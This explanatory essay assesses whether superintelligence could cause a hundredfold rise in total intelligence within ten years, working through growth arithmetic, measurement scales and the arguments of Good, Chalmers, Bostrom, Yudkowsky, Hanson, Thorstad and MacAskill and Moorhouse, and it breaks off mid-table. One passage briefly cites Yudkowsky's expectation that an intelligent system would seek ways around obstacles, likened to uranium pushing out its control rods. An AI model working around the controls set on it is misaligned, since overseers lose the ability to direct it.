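# Arguments for and against a hundredfold intelligence explosion within ten years

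## What the claim says and how intelligence could be counted

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical dramatic rise in intelligence over a short time, caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. It remained speculation for decades, but AI companies now delegate much of their research work to their own AI systems, and economists and computer scientists have begun to model what could follow. Authors define the term in different ways, often without numbers.

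One definition with numbers comes from *Will we see AGI this decade?* (2023), an episode of technology entrepreneur Soroush Pour's podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He recorded it in June with Hunter Jay, who runs a fruit-picking robotics company. Pour uses AGI to mean an artificial system that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful tasks that a human can do, and superintelligence to mean one that significantly exceeds human ability at most or all of those tasks. He defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic rise in the world's total intelligence, human and artificial combined. To make this concrete, he sets the threshold at growth of at least 100 times in less than ten years.

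The claim is that superintelligence, once it exists, would lead to a hundredfold growth in intelligence within ten years. It does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, so people can accept or reject it whether they expect superintelligence next year or only in 2100.

### How fast is a hundredfold in ten years?

A quantity that grows a hundredfold in exactly ten years grows about 58.5% a year (100^(1/10) ≈ 1.585), doubling roughly every 18 months. Pour's definition requires less than ten years, so the rate has to be slightly higher. At a steady 60% a year, a quantity ends the decade about 110 times as large as it began. A constant growth rate can therefore meet the definition, although the word "explosion" suggests a rising one.

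Whether a hundredfold increase in ten years is fast depends on what is growing. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100 times, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Computing power per dollar has grown much faster. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that it has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. At that rate it grows about 58 times in ten years, which is within a factor of two of the hundredfold threshold.

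Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion differently, as an acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Under their definition, progress must be fast compared with what would otherwise have happened, but no total amount of growth is required. Either kind of explosion could therefore occur without the other. If cumulative intelligence grew by 60% a year both before and after superintelligence arrived, it would pass the hundredfold threshold within a decade without any acceleration. If three years of such growth arrived in three months and progress then stalled, Chan and colleagues could call this an intelligence explosion, even though the total would have grown only about fourfold.

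The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes super-exponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, from singular growth, in which a modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and he argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply. Even a conclusive argument against singular growth would not refute Pour's claim, because ordinary exponential growth is enough to pass the hundredfold threshold.

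### How the feedback loop works

Most versions of the claim rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then help build theirs. Ord applies the term whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains soon diminish. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is already under way, since AI systems write code for new AI systems, but it does not guarantee an explosion.

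Chan and colleagues describe the loop in two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research tasks, they have the same effect as adding researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The loop can run quickly when the improvement is in software, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Improvements in hardware take longer, since companies have to manufacture the chips and build the data centres.

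Diminishing returns limit how much additional researchers speed up progress. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Additional researchers also duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it up. Economists often represent this duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, for example, 100 times as many researchers of the same ability would make progress only ten times as fast.

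Much of the debate uses a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with half the computation, the company's effective compute has doubled even though it has bought no new chips. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Their estimates imply the following times to a hundredfold increase, if each rate held:

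| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 11.4 years |
| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Effective compute | about 10 times | 2.0 years |

The three factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues conservatively round down to 10. Compounded yearly, this gives a factor of ten billion over a decade.

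If effective compute were the right measure of intelligence, the claim would be close to trivial. On these figures, effective compute has grown a hundredfold roughly every two years over the past decade, without producing superintelligence. However, effective compute measures what goes into AI systems, and how that relates to their abilities is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to one million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but essentially meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. The improvement was enormous, but it is hard to say what it would mean for GPT-4 to be 100,000 times as intelligent as GPT-2.

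### What would 100 times as much intelligence mean?

Statements like "100 times as much" make sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, shows which of two models is better but not by how much. An interval scale also gives meaning to the gaps between scores, but its zero point is arbitrary. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is ten degrees warmer than 10, but it is not twice as hot. The paper's examples of ratio scales for AI are training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters in a model, none of which measures intelligence. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score that a statistical model infers from test results, and such a score cannot show that one system is 100 times as capable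 as another.

Perrier adds that a single scale may not exist, because one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Ord points out that researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure. Most tests measure what a system can do. The computer scientist François Chollet argues that intelligence is instead the ability to learn new capabilities efficiently, so a system would rate lower the more data and computing power it used.

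The choice of scale can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees on what to measure. In chess, for example, the Elo ratings of programs have risen roughly in a straight line over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, Bradley-Terry strength. If one player has strength *a* and another has strength *b*, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), leaving draws aside. A player with 100 times an opponent's strength has odds of 100 to 1, which is a gap of 800 points on the usual Elo scale. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,800 therefore raises its Elo rating by 40% and its strength a hundredfold. As Ord notes, linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in strength.

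The time horizon raises a similar problem. This measure, popularised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need for the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) relates the time horizon to the error rate with a simple model. Suppose that a task consists of independent steps, and that the system gets each one wrong with probability ε. The longest task that it completes with probability *q* then has about −log(*q*)/ε steps, where log is the natural logarithm. At a 50% success rate, raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.99% therefore makes the time horizon 100 times longer, from about 69 steps to about 6,900.

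The better number to use depends on how someone works with the AI system. A person who checks its work after every step would barely notice the change, while one who wants to leave it alone with a long project would find it far more useful. A hundredfold increase in the time horizon is at least well defined, because the time horizon has a true zero. But according to Ord, a system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack abilities such as creativity or learning on the job. An infinite time horizon would only mean that the system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

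Ord also finds that some conclusions hold even if the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so researchers can look for singular growth without first choosing between the two. Pour's hundredfold threshold does depend on the scale. A quantity that rises from one million to 100 million has grown 100 times, but its logarithm to base 10 has only gone from 6 to 8. The threshold is much lower than singular growth, but whether the world has met it depends more on the choice of measure.

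The Legg-Hutter score, from which Genewein and colleagues take inspiration, is an attempt to define intelligence in full generality. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can compute it exactly, and it describes a single agent, with no rule for adding many agents' scores into a world total. It also has a maximum, and a score on any such scale can grow a hundredfold only if it starts at or below 1% of the maximum.

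### Counting workers and their output

The most practical alternative is to count labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse informally measure the research effort of AI systems by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. This count has a true zero and can be added across people and machines. Companies have begun to keep similar figures. In November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

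Taken literally, this would mean that AI already supplies about 85% of the labour there. But a count of workdays does not measure how valuable the work was, or how much of it depended on the people who directed the agents. The comparison with humans also becomes harder to make as AI systems improve. If a system solves a problem that no number of human researchers could solve, there is no obvious number of humans to equate it with.

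If intelligence is counted as labour, the growth required of AI depends on how much AI labour there is at the start. The world total includes human labour, so if human labour stays constant, AI labour must grow more than 100-fold to raise the total 100-fold. If AI labour equals human labour at the start, it must grow 199-fold. If it starts at 1% of human labour, it must grow 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year for ten years.

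The definition of superintelligence affects this starting point. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. By the time such a system exists, AI labour could already far exceed human labour, and much of the hundredfold growth might have happened. Pour's definition requires only that AI significantly exceed humans at most useful tasks. AI could meet it earlier, with more of the growth still to come.

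One could also measure the research produced instead of the workers. This is closer to what most people care about, and phrases such as "years of advances" refer to it. However, advances have no natural unit either, and because of diminishing returns, output can grow much more slowly than effort. Evidence that AI labour has grown a hundredfold is therefore weaker evidence that discoveries have grown as much.

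### More copies, faster copies and better minds

"More intelligence" could mean more AI systems, systems that think faster, or systems that think better. Companies can trade these against each other to some extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a company with twice as much inference compute (the computing power used to run trained models) could run twice as many AI researchers or give each one twice as much reasoning time. Companies could also use gains in training efficiency to make cheaper models or more capable ones.

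Copies are the easiest to count. A company can duplicate a trained model, including what it has learned, whereas a new human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once systems of that ability cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years.

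Speed helps where the work has to happen in sequence. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast does a year's thinking in less than four days. But some parts of research do not speed up with the researcher. For instance, training a leading model can take three months or more, and a faster mind may spend more of its time waiting for the result.

Improvements in the quality of thought are the hardest to express as a number, and they could matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They do not estimate the gain in research effort from smarter AI, so their figures leave it out. Ord similarly argues that models tracking only the efficiency of AI systems describe a "labour explosion" and give something like a lower bound,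 since AI could also do research to increase its own intelligence.

Pour's definition concerns a total, so read literally, it can be met by running more copies of a model. A sceptic could object that 100 copies of a model are no more intelligent than one, just as the world did not become four times as clever when its population grew from two billion to eight. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "intelligence", but a less convincing reason to expect little change, because the number of researchers affects what they achieve. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining a tenth as many human researchers as today, in which case AI progress would probably slow dramatically.

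## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and its critics

The original argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outperforms even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

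Good had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good called the development that would follow "explosive", meaning far faster than any science had developed before. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

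Good predicted the wrong date for an ultraintelligent machine, but that does not refute his claim about what would happen once one existed. His machine roughly meets Pour's definition of superintelligence, so the two claims start from about the same point. Good gives no figure for the growth that follows.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the first step of Good's argument. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can exceed that limit and design something more intelligent than itself. This is a strong argument for one improvement, but an explosion needs many, so Good also relies on an unstated premise that each improvement is large enough to make the next one possible. He gives no reason to expect the improvements to come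 quickly.

Another problem with comparing the machine to a single human is that teams design modern AI systems. A machine that surpasses the best individual researcher might still make slower progress than the thousands of people at a leading company. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference, if there is enough hardware.

### Chalmers and proportional gains

Chalmers uses "AI" for systems of at least human level, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "superintelligence" for AI++, the result of the explosion, whereas Pour uses the word for its starting point. Pour's claim therefore corresponds to the step from AI+ to AI++ in Chalmers's argument.

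That step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. Suppose that each system is δ times as intelligent as the one that designed it. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes log(100)/log(δ) generations. To fit them into ten years, each generation has to be short enough:

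| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Longest average generation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 12 | 10 months |
| 100% | 7 | 17 months |

Chalmers points out that the thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as the explosion requires, which could be as few as seven for the hundredfold threshold. Although he thinks that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the step from AI+ to AI++, he allows decades, so a reader can accept his argument and still reject the ten-year limit.

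He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total increase of only about 21%, however many generations follow. Even if the first gain were 100%, halving it each time would keep the total below a fivefold increase. Diminishing returns of this kind would defeat Pour's claim.

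A gentler decline in gains would not impose a ceiling. If successive gains were 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, each generation would add the same absolute amount of intelligence. Intelligence would grow a hundredfold after 99 generations, which would have to average about five weeks each to fit within ten years. How steeply returns diminish and how long each generation takes therefore matter more than whether returns diminish at all.

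Chalmers's evidence for proportional gains is thin, because one example cannot establish a general law. He notes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can decide whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

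Chalmers partly resolves the confusion between intelligence and design ability. He argues that the argument can start with any ability that improves itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities people care about improve along with it. But those abilities may not improve by the same amount. If programming ability had to grow 1,000 times to make scientific ability grow 100 times, 10% gains in programming ability per generation would take 73 generations instead of 49.

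Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people might decide not to build more intelligent systems, or that the systems might decide not to build successors. Either decision could keep growth below the threshold even if a hundredfold increase were technically easy.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turns the argument into a formula, which Thorstad examines in detail:

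Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. If an AI system does all the work of improving itself, and a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much optimization power, the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. The formula then gives the following requirements for a hundredfold increase in ten years:

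| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | Type of growth | Longest time the first doubling can take |
|---|---|---|
| halves | hyperbolic (infinite at a finite date) | 5 years |
| stays the same | exponential | 18 months |
| rises by 41% | quadratic | 5.5 months |
| doubles | linear | 5 weeks |

No row by itself rules out reaching the hundredfold threshold. Rising recalcitrance makes reaching it much harder, because early progress has to be fast enough to make up for the later slowdown.

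Bostrom argues for the most favourable case, in which recalcitrance halves. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, through better software and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). He then adds the systems' own contribution to their design. According to Thorstad, the first doubling in this model takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9, and intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures fit the equation d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*), where *a* is ln(2)/18 per month and, inside the brackets, 1 represents human effort and *I* the system's own. The same equation gives a hundredfold increase after about 17.7 months.

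Pour's claim does not need any of this acceleration. Doubling every 18 months is just enough for a hundredfold increase in ten years, and Bostrom assumes that trend before AI contributes. The claim depends on whether such a trend describes intelligence and whether it would continue.

Thorstad argues that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence and that human effort was far from constant. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that, with realistic assumptions, Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

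The 18-fold figure is less damaging than it sounds. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over the same period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. At that rate, keeping up the pace through a hundredfold increase (6.6 doublings) would require research effort to grow about 2.4-fold. If AI systems did the research and their numbers rose in line with computing power, they would supply much more. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) similarly observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the chipmaker Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew faster. Thorstad's conclusion about Bostrom's model therefore depends on his separate argument that intelligence improves far more slowly than hardware.

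Bostrom also lists ways recalcitrance could stay low. Developers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train AI systems on more data or give them more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why they should together cause an explosion. Bostrom further suggests that a single software insight could produce superintelligence, or that AI systems could cross a threshold in general reasoning and begin improving themselves rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis. His criticism of Bostrom's evidence is fair. However, more hardware matters more for Pour's claim than for Bostrom's, because extra copies of an AI system add to cumulative intelligence even if no copy becomes cleverer.

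### Yudkowsky and Hanson on who makes progress

Yudkowsky reframes the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can use its abilities to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which increase its abilities. The return is the size of that increase relative to the cognitive work invested.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay, the same *k* would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second. The example shows that a return above 1 is not enough to determine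 the speed of growth, though Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

He describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are below 1. Exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, and millions of AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up across the world.
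- In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far above 1, and one system rapidly improves itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

Yudkowsky favours the third outcome, partly because of evidence from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution does not seem to have faced steeply diminishing returns. People have also made all their technological progress with essentially the same brains, whereas an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own mind. The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but evolution and engineering are very different processes. Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem and proposes that researchers build models that historical evidence could refute. He refers readers to Chalmers and to a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser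 and Anna Salamon for answers to arguments that an explosion is impossible in principle.

He attributes a view close to the second outcome to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated at length online in late 2008. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later summary of Hanson's case. Hanson rejects the idea that a small team could find a powerful new design, keep it secret and see its AI system overtake the rest of the world within days or months. He argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that most economic progress does not come from basic research. He also argues that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years, and that much of the progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He thinks humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, which would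 make small differences between brains look more important than they were. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support these points less strongly than he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Yudkowsky accepts that sharing matters. Countries that fall behind can catch up by importing knowledge, while chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that improved human brains. He expects AI projects to resemble separate species more than trading countries, because their designs differ and the leaders may keep discoveries secret. But he admits that open-source chess programs, which improved quickly once developers shared their algorithms, moved him towards Hanson's position.

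This dispute does not matter for cumulative intelligence, because a hundredfold increase counts whether it takes place inside one system or across a million competing ones. Hanson, despite his scepticism about a lone self-improving machine, expects very rapid growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he estimates that the economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15. If machines could do most human mental work, he suggests, a similar jump could reduce the doubling time to between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable acceleration, and might grow a millionfold in the next two years.

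Hanson does not assume that the machines become more intelligent. Companies could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, the cost of computing would keep falling, and wider use would lead to more innovations. If machine labour grew about as fast as the economy, cumulative intelligence would pass the hundredfold threshold within about five years. Even a steady doubling every year would produce 1,024-fold growth in a decade.

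The weakness of Hanson's forecast is that he extrapolates from two or three earlier transitions with very different causes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what rule of inference could justify continuing the pattern, and argues for reasoning from causes instead. In a later post, *ai risk again*, Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade before the economy doubles every few months. A ten-year period that began early in this transition might therefore miss the hundredfold threshold, while one that began at the end would pass it within a few years.

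### Thorstad's objections and the hundredfold threshold

Thorstad objects to a more ambitious claim than Pour's. He attacks the hypothesis that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he requires extraordinary evidence for it. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold, which may be too slow to count as an explosion. At that rate, intelligence would increase 32-fold in ten years. Pour's threshold requires only slightly faster growth, so it needs less extraordinary evidence.

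The argument still needs evidence that growth would last. Thorstad cites the world's population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Instead, growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion, about five times what it was in 1900. AI's growth could slow in a similar way, and a fivefold increase would fall far short of the hundredfold threshold.

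One reason to expect a slowdown is diminishing returns to research, which Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs; by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining discoveries any easier, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, but AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. Thorstad also says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A hundredfold increase is large, but much smaller than the limitless growth in some models. The outcome depends on how quickly research effort grows compared with the difficulty, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines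 for AI software.

Bottlenecks could hold progress back even with plenty of researchers. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. This limits the speed of research but not the total progress it can produce, so a hundredfold increase in intelligence could still be possible. Suppose that intelligence would otherwise grow by 5% a year. Research at ten times the normal pace would fit a century of this growth into a decade, and 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 132. A bottleneck that stopped progress altogether could prevent such an increase. Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to look for ways around such obstacles, unlike a pile of uranium, which does not try to push out the rods that control it. Some obstacles, such as a shortage of factories or energy, do take time to remove. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make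 all these processes thousands of times more efficient overnight, but Pour's claim allows ten years.

A similar question is how far away the physical limits are. Thorstad expects further gains to become difficult because transistors are already so small, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers thinks evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the highest possible intelligence, and he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI. A ceiling on cumulative intelligence would make Pour's claim false only if the ceiling were less than 100 times the starting level, or if growth slowed well before reaching it.

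Thorstad's most serious objection to a hundredfold increase is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

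How much this matters depends on how intelligence relates to computing power. If intelligence rose with the logarithm of computing power, Pour's claim would fail, because a successor 100 times as intelligent as a system trained with 10²⁵ operations would need 10²⁵⁰⁰ operations. But intelligence could instead rise as a root of computing power, which is still slower than proportional growth. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in a decade if current trends held. Intelligence would then grow a hundredfold even if it rose only with the fifth root of effective compute.

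Which of these possibilities the evidence from games supports depends on the scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning at chess are one such measure, since they rise exponentially when Elo ratings rise steadily. Yudkowsky's figures show how much software improvements can contribute. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. That gap of roughly 500 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Thorstad could reasonably answer that the odds of winning at chess are not what anyone means by intelligence, but the same is true of Elo ratings.

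Counting labour avoids much of the difficulty, because the number of copies of a system can grow with the hardware even if no individual system improves. Thorstad's objection about performance does not apply to this growth, because it concerns how intelligent each agent becomes. But he also asks defenders of an explosion to explain why more intelligence, on whatever measure they choose, should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI.

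## MacAskill and Moorhouse: a hundredfold growth in AI workers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue for a hundredfold increase by counting intelligence as labour, without assuming that AI improves itself. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas in March 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. This hardly affects the total while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as the AI part. They thought that AI would probably reach this point within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

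They also give roughly even odds that a software feedback loop would make progress accelerate, but their main conclusion does not depend on this. In a forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse informally describes an intelligence explosion as a fast, lasting rise in what AI systems can do collectively, so his definition, like Pour's, concerns a total.

### Where the figure of 25 comes from

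MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If companies used both gains to run more copies of an equally able model, the number of copies could grow about 25-fold each year.

The tenfold figure is based on falling prices. In November 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By March 2025, a small open model that scored 73% cost about $0.04 per million. The price fell 500-fold in a little over two years, or about 15-fold a year, so tenfold is a cautious estimate from this example. Chan and colleagues cite a broader analysis that found prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability.

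The figure of 2.5 is less precise. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse get 2.7 by another method, combining the growth in AI companies' revenue with the falling cost of computation. More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. If each dollar bought 1.35 times as much computation as a year earlier, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, OpenAI's computing power grew about 2.9-fold.

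Multiplying the two trends counts improvements in chips twice, because better chips both lower the price of running a model and add to the stock of computing power. Removing the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware from the fall in prices reduces the total from 25-fold to about 18-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the tenfold figure with a theoretical argument, which is weaker than the price data. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, and they suggest that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model. This matches an experiment with a simple board game, but in a footnote they derive a different relationship for language models. A fourfold gain in training efficiency lets a company reach the same ability with half the parameters and half the data, and halving the parameters only halves the running cost. Running costs would then fall about 3.2-fold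 a year, and AI labour would grow about 8-fold. Actual prices have fallen faster, so companies have probably found other ways to cut costs.

They do not expect all these trends to last. The largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop the growth. In a moderate scenario for the coming decade, AI research effort grows about 12-fold a year. A conservative scenario covers the decade after AI matches human research effort, and assumes that training runs stop growing and there is no feedback loop. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. A later passage of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives ten-billion-fold as the low end, which does not match this scenario.

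MacAskill and Moorhouse also conclude that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before. This conclusion depends on dividing the annual percentage increase by 100. Growing 25-fold in a year is an increase of 2,400%, and a hundredth of that is 24%. At 24% a year, AI labour would grow less than ninefold in a decade, well short of the hundredfold threshold. If the slowdown instead means that a year's growth takes a century, AI labour would grow by only about 3% a year, more slowly than human research effort.

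### How many AI workers could one company run?

The growth needed for a hundredfold increase depends on how many AI workers there are at the start. To reach their estimate of at least millions of researchers for a single company, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number that an AI system uses to do one researcher's workday:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

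The second number could be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

That number comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. But a model does not necessarily achieve in eight hours what an expert would, so the figure is a better guide to how much text the models wrote than to how much research they did.

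Chan and colleagues follow a method that Epoch AI developed a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted them into workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so a workday of thought comes to 240,000 tokens and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, and gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

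Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives a much lower estimate, about 100,000 workers, though nobody knows exactly how much computation a brain performs. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

### From AI workers to a world total

Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people counts as one unit of intelligence, and so does each AI worker. With 20 million AI workers, the total starts at 8.02 billion, and a hundredfold increase would bring it to 802 billion. If the human population stays the same, this would take 794 billion AI workers. Their number would have to grow about 40,000-fold, or about 2.9-fold a year for ten years.

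The threshold is much easier to reach if only researchers count. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at roughly ten million. If all 20 million AI workers did research, they would already supply two-thirds of the total. They would have to grow about 150-fold, or 65% a year. The following table shows how the required growth depends on the starting number:

| AI workers at the start | Yearly growth needed, counting everyone | Yearly growth needed, counting only researchers |
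|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (brain comparison) | 4.90-fold | 2.51-fold |
| 2 million | 3.63-fold | 1.89-fold |
| 20 million | 2.88-fold | 1.65-fold |
| 200 million | 2.30-fold | 1.59-fold |

All these rates are far below 25-fold a year. Starting from 20 million AI workers, the total would reach the threshold after the following times:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in AI workers | Years, counting everyone | Years, counting only researchers |
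|---|---|---|---|
| Trends of March 2025 continue | 25-fold | 3.3 | 1.6 |
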